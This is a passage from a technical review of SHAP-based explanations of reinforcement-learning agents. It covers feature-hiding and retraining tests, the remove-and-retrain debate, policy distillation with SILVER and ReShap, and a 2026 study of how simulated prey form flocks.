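$$\mathrm{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\sigma(a_i)}\left(\frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{k=1}^{N_e}\bigl|\phi_{j,i}^{(k)}\bigr|\right)$$

Here $A$ is the number of action dimensions, $\sigma(a_i)$ is the standard deviation of action $i$, and $\phi_{j,i}^{(k)}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for action $i$ in the $k$-th explained observation. The inner sum is the usual mean absolute SHAP value.

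Suppose a neighbour's heading has a mean absolute SHAP value of 20 degrees per second for a prey's turning rate and 0.1 m/s² for its acceleration. Averaging these numbers would give acceleration almost no weight, and measuring the turning rate in radians per second could change the ranking of features. Dividing each value by the standard deviation of the corresponding output removes the units. If the standard deviations are 40 degrees per second and 0.2 m/s², both ratios are 0.5.

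The average can hide differences between actions. In the Swimmer task, one component of the front tip's velocity had the largest effect of any feature on one rotor but only a marginal effect on the other.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives every action dimension equal weight, even one that hardly varies. KernelSHAP's marginal filling can make this worse. Suppose a robot's action is the difference between two normally distributed sensor readings, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.995. The readings nearly cancel, so the action has a standard deviation of only 0.1. KernelSHAP varies the readings independently, which gives each a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.8. Dividing this by 0.1 gives each reading an importance of about 8, although the action barely changes.

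If an action never varies, its standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined. This can happen with trained agents. One of the video-game agents that Qian and colleagues studied chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and its SHAP values were negligible. An analyst should therefore also report each action dimension separately, and leave out any whose variation is too small to matter in the task.

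### Hiding one feature from a trained agent

In their second experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues compared this importance score with the agent's return in the same six tasks. They computed SHAP values for 1,000 observations, using 1,000 background observations. Then, for each feature, they ran the unchanged policy for 100 episodes with that feature replaced by its average over the explained observations.

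The table shows the correlation between a feature's importance and the average return when that feature is hidden. A strongly negative correlation means that hiding more important features reduced the return more.

| Task | Features | Return with all features | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.909 | 83% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 279 | −0.829 | 69% |
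| Walker2d | 17 | 4,470 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

These correlations are imprecise because each is computed from only 8 to 27 features of one trained agent. A standard 95% confidence interval is about −0.57 to −0.98 for Swimmer and −0.07 to −0.81 for HalfCheetah. The relationship is real in most tasks, but too loose to predict the effect of hiding a particular feature.

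For Hopper, a one-legged robot, hiding any feature reduced the return drastically and by almost the same amount, so there was little difference for the importance scores to predict.

Videos of the other robots showed why some features with low scores were essential. Without those features, the robot fell over or left the range of positions in which the simulator lets an episode continue. The importance score is an average over the steps of normal operation, so a feature gets a low score if it matters only in the one step in a hundred when the robot starts to tip, even though a wrong action at that step can end the episode. Hiding a feature also leads the robot into situations that its normal logs don't contain, and the SHAP values don't describe its behaviour there.

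Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that such surprises are more likely in tasks with sudden, irreversible failures, such as Hopper, where the robot can fall, than in tasks like Swimmer, where it can't. A prey would face the same kind of failure if a single capture ended its episode. Engelhardt and colleagues also suggest that SHAP may fail to handle interactions between features. Shapley values do include joint effects, as in the toy prey example, but they divide those effects among the features, so the scores don't show which features have to work together.

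An average return can be misleading too. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid the angle of Swimmer's front tip, the returns had one high peak and one low peak, and the average fell between them, describing neither outcome. The robot has to move its rear rotor to the side opposite the tip. Without the angle, the policy still receives the tip's angular velocity, but that is zero at the end of a swing on either side. If the policy's output suits the side the tip is actually on, the robot swims well. Otherwise it stops completely.

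Hiding several features at once often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each of them alone had done little harm. Redundancy would explain this. Suppose an agent earns 100 points as long as it has at least one of two sensors. Hiding either one leaves its score unchanged, but hiding both reduces it to zero. In a flock, one neighbour's heading may be redundant in the same way if the other five neighbours show the same direction, so an analyst should also hide all six headings together.

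The average is a poor replacement value for a flock, because a predator's average relative position can be close to (0, 0), the value that marks an empty slot. The experiment would then show how a prey acts when no predator seems to be present, rather than when the predator's position is unknown.

### What hiding and retraining each show

Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether Hopper's task requires every feature or whether only their trained agent did. They trained new agents from scratch, each with one feature set to zero throughout training and evaluation. None matched the original return of 3,660, but all reached about 3,000 or more except those without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the angular velocity of the foot. The other eight of the eleven features were therefore largely replaceable, although the original agent failed when any one of them was removed.

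Hiding a feature from a fixed policy tests whether that policy needs the feature. Retraining tests whether an agent can learn the task without it. The two results together are more informative than either alone:

| Return of the fixed policy | Return after retraining | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Recovers | This policy relies on the feature, but other features can replace it |
| Falls | Stays low | The task requires the feature, or the new training run failed |
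| Holds up | Holds up | The feature is unused or redundant |
| Holds up | Falls | The new training run failed |

The last row follows because a fixed policy with one feature held constant is a policy that does not use that feature. An equally large network could represent it, so successful retraining should do at least as well. Reinforcement learning results vary from run to run, so distinguishing a necessary feature from an unlucky run would require training several new agents per feature.

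Both experiments are interventions, so they give better evidence of cause than a correlation in the logs. The fixed-policy test measures how replacing the feature with a constant changes the original agent's return. It can't separate the loss of information from the effect of an unfamiliar input, because the network never encountered that constant during training. Retraining removes the unfamiliarity but produces a different agent, which may have learned another way to move, so its return is weak evidence of what caused the original agent's actions. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore don't expect the original SHAP scores to predict the retrained returns, and for Hopper the correlation was only 0.205.

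To explain outcomes, Beechey and colleagues use the return as the payoff in the Shapley formula, which measures a feature's contribution to the return more directly. In the example with two redundant sensors, each would get 50 points, whereas hiding them one at a time suggests both are worthless. *BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing the return with a measure of some other behaviour. For a flock, that measure could be how closely the prey's headings agree, which the SHAP values of a single turning rate don't explain.

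Engelhardt and colleagues left this approach for future work because it takes more computation. With 100 episodes per coalition, Swimmer's 8 features would require 25,600 episodes. Ant's 27 features form 134 million coalitions, so the analyst would have to sample them.

Training one network to handle missing features avoids both unfamiliar inputs and a new training run for every coalition. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network to choose actions and to compute Shapley values. In tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, where exact values are available, explanations from this network of the expected return and its uncertainty were more accurate than those from the comparison methods. But an agent has to be built this way from the start, so for an existing prey policy the network would be another retrained substitute.

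### The dispute over remove-and-retrain tests

Researchers have dealt with the same problem in image classifiers since Hooker and colleagues proposed the remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The test evaluates an attribution method by how it ranks the pixels in each image. The analyst replaces the top-ranked pixels with an uninformative value in both the training and test images, trains a new classifier and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking is supposed to be.

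The argument for retraining is that a fixed classifier may fail on a damaged image just because it has never seen one like it. *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023) applies this reasoning to policies that learn from demonstrations and calls it improper to train a policy once and then feed it masked images. The method retrains several policies at each removal rate, because judging importance from a single training run is too risky.

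Hooker and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses of ROAR. The retrained model is not the one that produced the attributions, and accuracy may stay high until every copy of redundant information is removed. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses the redundancy by removing words in stages and recomputing importance after each round of retraining. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) also objects that ROAR tests which variables matter to a model's accuracy rather than to any specific prediction. SHAP values explain specific predictions, so a low ROAR score doesn't prove them wrong.

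This makes one poor result for SHAP hard to interpret. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained classifiers kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by DeepSHAP were removed. Redundancy can't be the whole reason, because removing the pixels ranked highest by several other methods did reduce accuracy on the same images. But those methods may have had an unfair advantage, since some of them produce smooth maps, and removing the highest-ranked pixels in a smooth map removes whole regions.

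Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found strong evidence of such an advantage. On photographs of 200 bird species, a classifier retrained with a random half of the pixels removed was 71% accurate, while one retrained with a single random rectangle of the same area removed was 28% accurate. Neither mask contained any information about the classifier. Blurring attribution maps with a Gaussian filter improved their scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. They also proved, with a two-feature example, that a ranking with no information about the model can get a perfect score if it happens to remove the feature that determines the label.

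*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) still retrains the model, but changes the procedure to correct the distortions retraining causes, and adds variants that need less computation. Even for images, then, it remains unsettled whether explanations should be evaluated on a fixed model or a retrained one.

Some of these objections don't apply to the Hopper experiment, which removed the same feature from every observation and so had no mask whose shape could favour one ranking. Redundancy still matters, however. Retraining also changes more for an agent than for a classifier, because a new agent collects its own data, while a classifier trains on the same images with some pixels missing. In a flock, retraining with a hidden feature would change what the neighbours do and therefore what every prey observes.

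### Reading SHAP values over time

SHAP assigns a value to every feature at every time step, so analysts often plot the values over an episode. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) developed such a plot for a simulated car in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*. It plots each of seven features along the route and colours the curve red where the feature increases acceleration, blue where it reduces acceleration and grey where it has little effect. At 270 metres, for example, the car's action was 1.0, which is full acceleration. The average action was 0.08 and the current speed limit contributed 1.45, so the other features together contributed −0.53.

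Engelhardt and colleagues warn against reading a jump in a feature's SHAP value over time as a change in its importance. In their Swimmer example, the SHAP value of a tip velocity for one rotor changes steeply around steps 10 and 25. The rotor's action also jumps at those steps, and because the SHAP values must add up to the action minus its average, a feature that contributes much of the action must jump with it. The changes therefore don't show that the velocity first has a major positive effect and then a major negative one.

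For instance, suppose the average action is 0 and a feature always contributes two thirds of the action. When the action switches from 0.9 to −0.9, the feature's SHAP value switches from 0.6 to −0.6. The SHAP curve drops by 1.2, but the feature is as important as before. Plotting the action above the SHAP values, as Engelhardt and colleagues do, makes this easy to see.

A value near zero can also mislead. In the car's diagram, the colour for velocity fades from red to grey as the car approaches the speed limit. If a policy reduces acceleration by a constant amount $k$ for every unit of velocity $v$, the SHAP value of velocity is $-k(v-\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the average velocity in the background set. This value is zero at the average velocity, even though the policy responds to velocity as strongly there as at any other speed. Grey can therefore mean that the feature is near its average,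 not that the policy ignores it.

In flocks, SHAP values can also jump when one predator overtakes another. The two swap slots, and the values of both slots can change abruptly even if the prey's action hardly changes. An analyst can check for this by recording which animal occupies each slot.

### Rebuilding the policy in SILVER and ReShap

If SHAP values capture how a policy works, it should be possible to use them to build a simpler policy that performs as well. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, tried this with a method now known as SILVER, for agents that choose between two actions:

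1. Compute the SHAP values of all features in each recorded state.
2. Sort the states by their SHAP values into one cluster per action.
3. Find points about equally far from the two cluster centres, and look up the states they came from.
4. Fit a linear equation to these boundary states. Its sign determines the action.

They tested the method on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole by moving left or right. For one agent, the resulting rule was to push left if

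$$-0.193x - 0.523\dot{x} - \theta - \dot{\theta} + 0.0014 > 0$$

and right otherwise, where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle and the dots mark velocities. Rules built from three different agents all reached the maximum return of 500 over 10 episodes. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, two of the three rules did better than the original agents and one did slightly worse.

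The success in CartPole is weaker evidence for SHAP than it seems. Qian and colleagues later got comparable returns by fitting linear rules to all recorded states, without using SHAP values to select any. Evidently, a simple linear rule can solve the task and can be found without SHAP.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER to two Atari games, MsPacman with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18. They used SHAP values to find one boundary state for each pair of actions, which gave 36 states in MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner. They then labeled each state with the original policy's action and fitted simple models to the labeled states. Decision trees generally did best, and some slightly outperformed the original agents.

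Matching the original policy's actions did not guarantee a good return. One model in MsPacman matched them in 82.9% of states but performed poorly, while a tree in RoadRunner matched them in only 54.7% and outperformed the original. A few wrong actions at critical moments can lower the return more than many minor differences, as they did for the robots with hidden features.

ReShap, by Qian and colleagues, also extends SILVER and fits the simple models to every recorded state and action. The table gives the simple models' returns as a percentage of the original agent's, for agents trained with the standard algorithms PPO, DQN and A2C. It leaves out the A2C agents in the Atari games, which only ever chose one action.

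| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

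ReShap computes SHAP values to describe the policy but does not use them to fit the simple models, so these returns do not test SHAP. The trees are also harder to read than the printed versions suggest, because those stop after three levels of questions, while the returns come from the full trees.

Both Atari papers include a user study, the first with 30 participants and the second with 50. Participants saw four MsPacman states and a decision tree, worked out which action the tree would choose, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, but neither paper's text gives an average accuracy, response time or trust rating. The second study may not have used the new ReShap tree. Its questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the tree in the earlier paper, while the ReShap tree splits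 on features 7, 11 and 13 with thresholds of about 20 or less. Correct answers would show that participants could read the tree, but they wouldn't show that the SHAP values are right.

A fairer test for a prey would fit one simple policy to the features with the highest SHAP scores and others to equally many features chosen at random. If the SHAP-based policy reproduced the turning rate better and also survived longer, that would show the ranking is useful. Linear regression might do better here than in the games, because turning rates are continuous. It failed in RoadRunner because the 18 actions are numbered arbitrarily, so a value between two action numbers has no meaning.

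## The predator and prey study of 2026

In July 2026, Mi and colleagues used SHAP to investigate why simulated prey form groups when their rewards don't depend on grouping. They computed SHAP values for the actions of individual prey and checked the results by retraining the policy. They also introduced a second tool, the Agent Response Map, to connect individual turns to the shape of the herd. The question and the simulation both date from 2023.

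### Flocks without a reward for flocking

Earlier simulations usually rewarded flocking in some way. Li and colleagues mention one that penalised agents for losing their neighbours and another that rewarded prey for reducing the dangerous area around them. The study's own reward function leaves out all such terms. A prey receives −1 while a predator touches it, and the predator receives +1. The prey stays in the simulation after a capture, so its penalty continues until the two separate.

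Predators and prey learned at the same time, over 2,000 episodes of 100 time steps. Li and colleagues measured the result with a degree of sparsity and a degree of alignment:

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\langle d\rangle}{D} \qquad \text{alignment}=\Bigl\langle \cos\frac{\varphi}{2}\Bigr\rangle$$

Here $d$ is the distance from a prey to the nearest other prey, $\varphi$ is the angle between their headings, and $D$ is the largest possible distance in the arena. The angle brackets stand for the average over all prey and time steps. Alignment is 1 if nearest neighbours always face the same way and 0 if they always face opposite ways.

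During training, sparsity fell from 22% to 19% and alignment rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The starting values are close to chance, since ten randomly placed prey have an expected sparsity of 23% and random headings give an alignment of 0.64. The prey moved only slightly closer together, from about 0.31 m to 0.27 m apart in an arena 2 m wide. These averages include the start of each episode, when the prey were still scattered. Once flocks had formed, sparsity was about 15% and alignment about 0.96, equivalent to a difference of roughly 33° between neighbours' headings.

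Changing the conditions changed the strength of the effect:

| Training condition | Sparsity | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal top speeds, view of the whole arena | 19% | 0.82 |
| Predators faster than prey, 5:3 | 18% | 0.85 |
| View limited to a third of the largest distance | 20.5% | 0.75 |
| No predators | no change from the start | no change from the start |

Prey trained without predators never flocked. But prey trained with predators stayed aligned after Li and colleagues removed the predators, so their alignment can't come only from fleeing the same predator in the same direction.

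### How the prey move and what it costs them

In the simulation by Mi and colleagues, each agent's heading θ, velocity *v* and position *x* change by these amounts at every time step:

$$\Delta\theta = a_R\,\Delta t \qquad \Delta v = \frac{f_d + f_e + a_F h}{m}\,\Delta t \qquad \Delta x = v\,\Delta t$$

The policy chooses the turning rate $a_R$ and the forward acceleration $a_F$. The unit vector $h$ points along the heading. The other terms are the drag $f_d$, the elastic force $f_e$ when agents collide, the mass $m$ and the length of a time step $\Delta t$.

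The 2026 study doesn't list the constants, but Li and colleagues do for the original simulation. A prey has a mass of 1 kg and a drag of 2 N for every m/s of speed, and a time step lasts 0.1 s. Acceleration ranges from 0 to 1 m/s², so a prey can brake only by letting drag slow it down. The turning rate ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 radians per second.

With these constants, a prey at full acceleration settles at 0.5 m/s, which is also its speed limit. Its tightest turning circle at that speed is 2 m across, as wide as the arena, and a half turn takes 63 time steps. A prey therefore has to start turning long before a predator arrives. Its speed changes much faster, falling by 20% at every step if it stops accelerating.

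The rewards also favour swimming at full speed. Besides the −1 for contact, each agent receives an energy penalty of $0.01|a_F| + 0.1|a_R|$. The penalty per time step is 0.01 for full acceleration and 0.05 for the sharpest turn, so one step in contact with a predator is penalised as much as 100 steps of full acceleration.

The arena comes in two versions. One has walls, with a penalty of 0.1 for touching them. In the other, an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the opposite side, which imitates open space. Mi and colleagues did their SHAP analysis in the open version.

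In the standard 2023 setup, a prey can see across the whole arena. With three predators, it always observes all of them, and only the prey beyond the nearest six are missing from its observation. Three of the six predator slots therefore always contain zeros. The features in those slots have a SHAP value of exactly zero, because replacing them with values from the background set changes nothing.

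The policy network has three layers of 64 units, or about 11,000 parameters if the observation has 41 numbers. A critic network of the same size estimates future reward and guides the training. Mi and colleagues report that groups form with both MADDPG, which trains a deterministic policy, and MAPPO, which trains a stochastic one. They don't specify which algorithm trained the policy they explained.

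### What SHAP showed about turning

Mi and colleagues used 100 random background observations for their log of 50 prey over 500 time steps. They don't name the SHAP estimator or report testing other background sizes.

The choice of estimator could affect the results. The study's plots show the ten most influential features for each action. If the SHAP values came from KernelSHAP with its default limit of ten features per explanation, a feature with a moderate effect everywhere could be missing from many explanations.

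The nearest predator's relative position had the strongest effect on the turning rate. Sampling error probably doesn't change this result, even though using 100 background observations from one log could leave an error of about a fifth of the spread between SHAP values computed from single background observations. Differences between lower-ranked features are less certain, and Mi and colleagues give no error bars for them.

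The 2026 study interprets the result to mean that prey turn mainly in response to how close the predator is. SHAP values for the predator's *x* and *y* coordinates can't establish that, because together they encode both its distance and its direction. A prey that turned away from the nearest predator at the same rate at any distance would also produce high SHAP values for the predator's position. An analyst could separate the two by describing the predator's position as distance and bearing and computing SHAP values for those.

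The ranking also compares single features, so six neighbouring prey with modest SHAP values could together affect the turn more than one predator does. Treating all the prey as one player and all the predators as another would show which group matters more.

### Why *x* and *y* received different values

The *x* and *y* components had different SHAP values, even though no direction is special in open space. Mi and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The logged observations are not independent, which can produce a directional bias. SHAP values also depend on context, since the prey needs to turn differently for a predator ahead than for one at the same distance to the side.

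Whether these reasons hold depends on the coordinate frame. Neither they nor Li and colleagues specify which way the axes of a "relative position" point. The documentation of POSGGym's *Predator Prey Continuous*, a similar simulation, does specify that an agent's sensor readings are ordered relative to the agent's direction.

There are two clues that the axes are fixed to the world. First, the observation includes the prey's own heading. In open space, the network would need the heading if the axes were fixed to the world, but not if they turned with the prey's body. This clue is weak because the same observation is also used in the walled arena, where the heading is useful in either frame. Second, the simplest way to program a relative position is to subtract one stored position from another, which gives world axes.

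A gap is expected if the axes turn with the body. If they are fixed to the world, the second reason can explain a gap in a single observation but not in the average, because rotated versions of the same scene cancel it out. The first reason is a much better explanation. With the 2023 constants, a prey can complete at most four full turns in 500 time steps, and prey in a flock turn together, so the log may contain few distinct headings. If the flock swims mostly east, a predator's *y* coordinate determines whether it is on the left or right, so *y* gets more credit. If the flock swims mostly north, *x* gets more credit instead.

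The network itself could also be asymmetric. Its heading input jumps from 180° to −180° when a prey faces west, and nothing in the training forces it to steer equally well in all directions.

An analyst can tell a biased log from a lopsided network by rotating every logged scene by 90°, including the background observations, and recomputing the SHAP values. With world axes, a gap between the two coordinates' SHAP values switches direction if the log caused it and stays the same if the network did.

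The SHAP value for the prey's own position provides another check. It should be near zero because every location in the open arena is equivalent, provided that relative positions also wrap around the edges. A clearly nonzero value would mean that the network has learned a spurious pattern or that the sample is too small.

### Retraining without orientations or positions

Mi and colleagues tested whether the important features cause the behaviour by retraining the policy with some features masked. They also ran the original policy with its acceleration fixed.

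| Change | New training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' orientations masked | Yes | Prey still align and form groups |
| Relative positions masked | Yes | Coordination disappears |
| Acceleration fixed at its maximum | No | Prey still form compact groups |

They tested the retrained policies on 20 random seeds, which could mean either 20 training runs or 20 random starts with one trained policy. The difference matters most for the masked positions, because only repeated training would rule out the possibility that a single training run failed by bad luck.

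The retrained prey align without any information about one another's headings. The network has no memory, so it can't infer a neighbour's heading from how that neighbour moved since the last step. In the classic model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, by contrast, each particle adopts the average direction of its neighbours. The experiment shows that such copying is unnecessary for alignment, although the original prey may still have used it, since retraining produces a different policy.

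The result for positions is harder to interpret. Without relative positions, a prey can't tell where the predators are, so it can't learn to flee from them. It may fail to coordinate only because it has nothing to respond to. Mi and colleagues conclude that relative position is the critical feature for coordination. The result fits that conclusion, but the experiment doesn't separate the positions of predators from those of other prey.

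It therefore doesn't test the most specific SHAP result, the importance of the nearest predator. A better test would mask only the positions and orientations of the other prey. If the prey still formed groups, avoiding the same predators would be enough to bring them together. If they didn't, grouping would also require the prey to respond to one another.

### Why acceleration got almost no attribution

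Even the most influential feature for acceleration, the predator's position, had a negligible SHAP value. Mi and colleagues found this counterintuitive, since one might expect prey to speed up when a predator approaches.

SHAP values only explain differences from the average action. If the network always outputs an acceleration of 0.98 m/s², the baseline is 0.98 and every SHAP value is zero. The prey still needs this acceleration, because drag would otherwise remove about 90% of its speed within ten time steps. Near-zero values therefore show that acceleration hardly varies with the observation. With energy penalties this low, constant full acceleration would be a sensible policy for a prey.

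Whether a SHAP value is small also depends on how much the acceleration varies. A value of 0.01 m/s² is tiny compared with the full range of 1 m/s², but it would be large if the acceleration varied by only 0.02 m/s². Mi and colleagues don't report how much the acceleration varied.

The study's fixed-acceleration test shows that prey can form groups by steering alone. But if the trained prey already swim at nearly full acceleration, the test changed very little and its result was almost certain. The original policy's average acceleration would show how demanding the test was. The number of captures would also be useful, because slowing down at the right moment might save an individual prey even if it has no effect on the group.

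### The Agent Response Map

A list of SHAP values doesn't show where in the arena a prey turns left or right, or where it ends up. Mi and colleagues introduced the Agent Response Map (ARM) to fill this gap. It works as follows:

1. Stop the simulation at one moment, with all predators and prey in place.
2. Put a virtual prey at one point of the arena. The other agents can't see it, so it doesn't affect them.
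3. Work out what the virtual prey would observe there, and feed this observation into the policy network.
4. Colour the point according to the network's output, such as the turning rate.
5. Repeat this for points all over the arena.

A map of 100 by 100 points takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas KernelSHAP, with its default settings and 100 background observations, would need 213,000 to explain one observation.

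To make the maps easier to read, Mi and colleagues kept the predators still until *t* = 100, let them hunt until *t* = 150 and then stopped them again. The maps of the turning rate showed a sharp edge along the boundary of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the arena into regions according to which predator is nearest.

Suppose a prey is facing north between one predator to the west and another to the east. It turns right if it is slightly closer to the western predator, and left if it is slightly closer to the eastern one. Both turns lead back to the line halfway between the predators, so prey from either side gather there and swim along it.

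The colours on such a map depend on which way the virtual prey faces. If the prey in the example faces south, it must turn left in the western half and right in the eastern half to reach the same line. Mi and colleagues don't state the heading or speed of their virtual prey, which readers would need to reproduce the maps.

### How strong the Voronoi result is

Mi and colleagues checked the result in two ways. They first measured how steeply the turning rate changes between neighboring points on the map. This gradient was about 40 near the Voronoi boundary and below 5 elsewhere. The exact ratio depends on the spacing of the points, because a sudden jump produces a larger gradient on a finer grid. A swing from −0.5 to 0.5 radians per second gives a gradient of 40 between points 2.5 cm apart, and 100 between points 1 cm apart.

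They then measured the distance between the prey and the boundary. It settled near 0.05, fluctuated while the predators hunted, and recovered within 30 seconds after the hunting stopped. This held for four ratios of predator speed to prey speed, although the prey strayed farther and took longer to return when the predators were twice as fast. If the distance is in metres, 0.05 is close, because a randomly placed prey in a 2 m arena with three evenly spread predators would be about 0.2 m from the boundary on average.

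For comparison, they ran three rule-based models of flocking, including Vicsek's. These settled at a distance of about 0.10. After a sudden push at *t* = 120, the trained prey stayed within 0.15 of the boundary and soon returned, while all three models exceeded 0.15.

The prey seem to gather at the boundary, but it is less clear what they have learned. Mi and colleagues conclude that the agents implicitly learn the geometry of their environment and use it as a target. A much simpler rule would have a similar effect. A prey that always turns away from the nearest predator moves towards the boundary until another predator becomes the nearest, and then turns back. The three flocking models are a weak comparison because they mainly describe how animals respond to one another. A model in which prey only turn away from the nearest predator would be a better comparison.

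The sharp edge on the map also arises because the nearest and second-nearest predators swap slots in the observation at the Voronoi boundary. The policy network is continuous, so its output can jump only where its input jumps, as it does at this swap. Even an untrained network would usually show an edge there. Mi and colleagues attribute the edge to the opposite turns prey need to make on either side. Both explanations can be true, since the swap makes a jump possible and training determines its size. A map made with an untrained network would show how much of the edge comes from the swap alone.

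The rest of the map gives better evidence of what the network learned. Slots also swap where the second- and third-nearest predators are equally far away and where the order of the neighbouring prey changes, but the gradient apparently stayed below 5 there. The network thus seems to respond strongly to a change in the nearest predator's slot and only weakly to changes in the others, which agrees with the SHAP ranking.

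### Walls and target shapes

In the walled arena, prey may turn in response to a predator or a wall. To separate the two responses, Mi and colleagues fixed the predator's relative position at (0, 0) in every prey's observation. The prey swam in a stable swirl without hitting the walls. Li and colleagues had already seen swirling in the walled arena, but only when touching a wall was penalized.

This also tests how a fixed policy behaves when a feature is hidden. SHAP had ranked the direction of the nearest predator highest in open space, but the prey still moved as a group without it. The hidden direction was set to (0, 0), which is also the code for an empty slot, so the prey may have treated the predator as absent rather than on top of them.

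Mi and colleagues then mapped the critic's output instead of the policy's. The critic's estimate of future reward fell towards the walls, and it was higher at the prey's actual positions than at the nearest points on the wall. This fits the idea that the swirl keeps prey away from the walls. But the critic doesn't choose the actions, so its map shows where estimated reward is high but doesn't explain why a prey turns.

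The study used the same kind of map for a cooperative task in which robots spread out to fill a target shape, either a star or the letter B. At first, the critic gave the highest values to the empty centre of the shape. As robots filled the centre, the highest values moved to the edge. The pattern was similar for the letter B, even with random noise in the robots' observations. The study did not use SHAP for this task.

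### What the map and the SHAP values each reveal

The ARM shows how a turn changes from place to place, which SHAP values do not. In the earlier example of the prey between the two predators, SHAP may attribute a sharp right turn on one side of the line, and a sharp left turn on the other, to the nearest predator's position. The average magnitude shows that the feature is influential, while the signed values cancel out when averaged. Neither average shows that there is a line or that prey gather on it.

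The map also avoids most of the impossible observations that KernelSHAP creates. The simulator computes everything the virtual prey sees from one real scene, so the neighbours are in the right order and don't overlap. The map doesn't require a background set.

On the other hand, the ARM can't divide an action among features. Moving the virtual prey changes its position relative to every predator and every other prey at once, so if the turning rate changes, the map doesn't show which neighbour caused it. SHAP values can separate the neighbours' contributions, and they also cover features that a map of positions can't show, such as the neighbours' headings. SHAP can also summarise thousands of observations, whereas each map shows a single moment.

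Neither analysis explains why prey still flock when there are no predators. Mi and colleagues also saw these flocks, in which the prey kept their headings aligned but no longer moved closer together. Without predators there is no Voronoi boundary to gather on, and the nearest predator's slot is empty, so the alignment must have another cause. A SHAP analysis of a log without predators could help find it. All the predator features would be zero in both the explained observations and the background set, so SHAP would divide each turn among the other prey's positions and headings and the prey's own state.

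## Applications to drone swarms, traffic signals, electricity markets and robots

Mi and colleagues applied SHAP directly to the prey's policy network, which had two continuous actions. In other applications of SHAP to trained agents, usually the agents choose from a list of actions, only one agent learns, or SHAP explains another model instead of the policy. No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied SHAP directly to a continuous policy that learned alongside other policies.

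The five closest applications come from different fields. *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues) presents a controller for quadrotor drones, tested with up to 100 simulated drones and 16 real ones. *MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool for inspecting the networks that control traffic lights. ASSUME's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial* explains a power plant's bids in a simulated electricity market. *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) studies a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. *K-SHAP* (Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2023) uses SHAP values to sort anonymous stock-market orders by trading strategy.

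| Application | Output explained | Players | Background set | Finding | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | A neighbour's attention weight, as predicted by a tree model | Variables such as the neighbour's distance and collision risk | Not reported in the main text | Distance and rank by distance matter most | None reported |
| Traffic signals | Outputs of each agent's networks | Queue lengths and other traffic data, some from other intersections | Not reported | Features from other intersections often rank high | Case studies, interviews and a user study, but no test of the SHAP values |
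| Electricity market | Two bid prices | 38 forecasts, past prices and plant data | 85% of the logged observations; number not reported | All values are small; the price forecast seven hours ahead ranks first | None reported |
| TurtleBot3 | Mean forward speed and mean turning rate | 180 laser readings, plus distance and angle to the goal | Not reported | Nearby columns push the robot away; values for the walls look random | None reported |
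| Anonymous traders | The order predicted by one model of all traders | 20 or 29 features of the market | Not reported | Clusters of SHAP values partly match the strategies | Comparison with the true strategies in simulated markets |

Four of the five sources don't describe their background set, so readers can't tell which average output the SHAP values start from.

### Explaining a stand-in for the policy

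Each drone in the swarm pays attention to its six nearest neighbours. Its network gives neighbour $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{r} e^{z_r}}$$

The weights determine how much each neighbour contributes to a summary, which the policy receives together with the drone's own observation.

To find out what these weights depend on, Zhou and colleagues recorded them while drones flew through obstacles in swarms of different sizes. They then trained an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the weights from variables such as distance, relative turn rate and time to collision. The SHAP values explain this tree model, which had an R² of 0.618 on data held out from training. Zhou and colleagues state that the values do not characterise the neural policy.

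An attention weight is therefore the sum of the baseline, the SHAP values and an error that SHAP doesn't explain:

$$\alpha = \phi_0 + \sum_k \phi_k + \varepsilon$$

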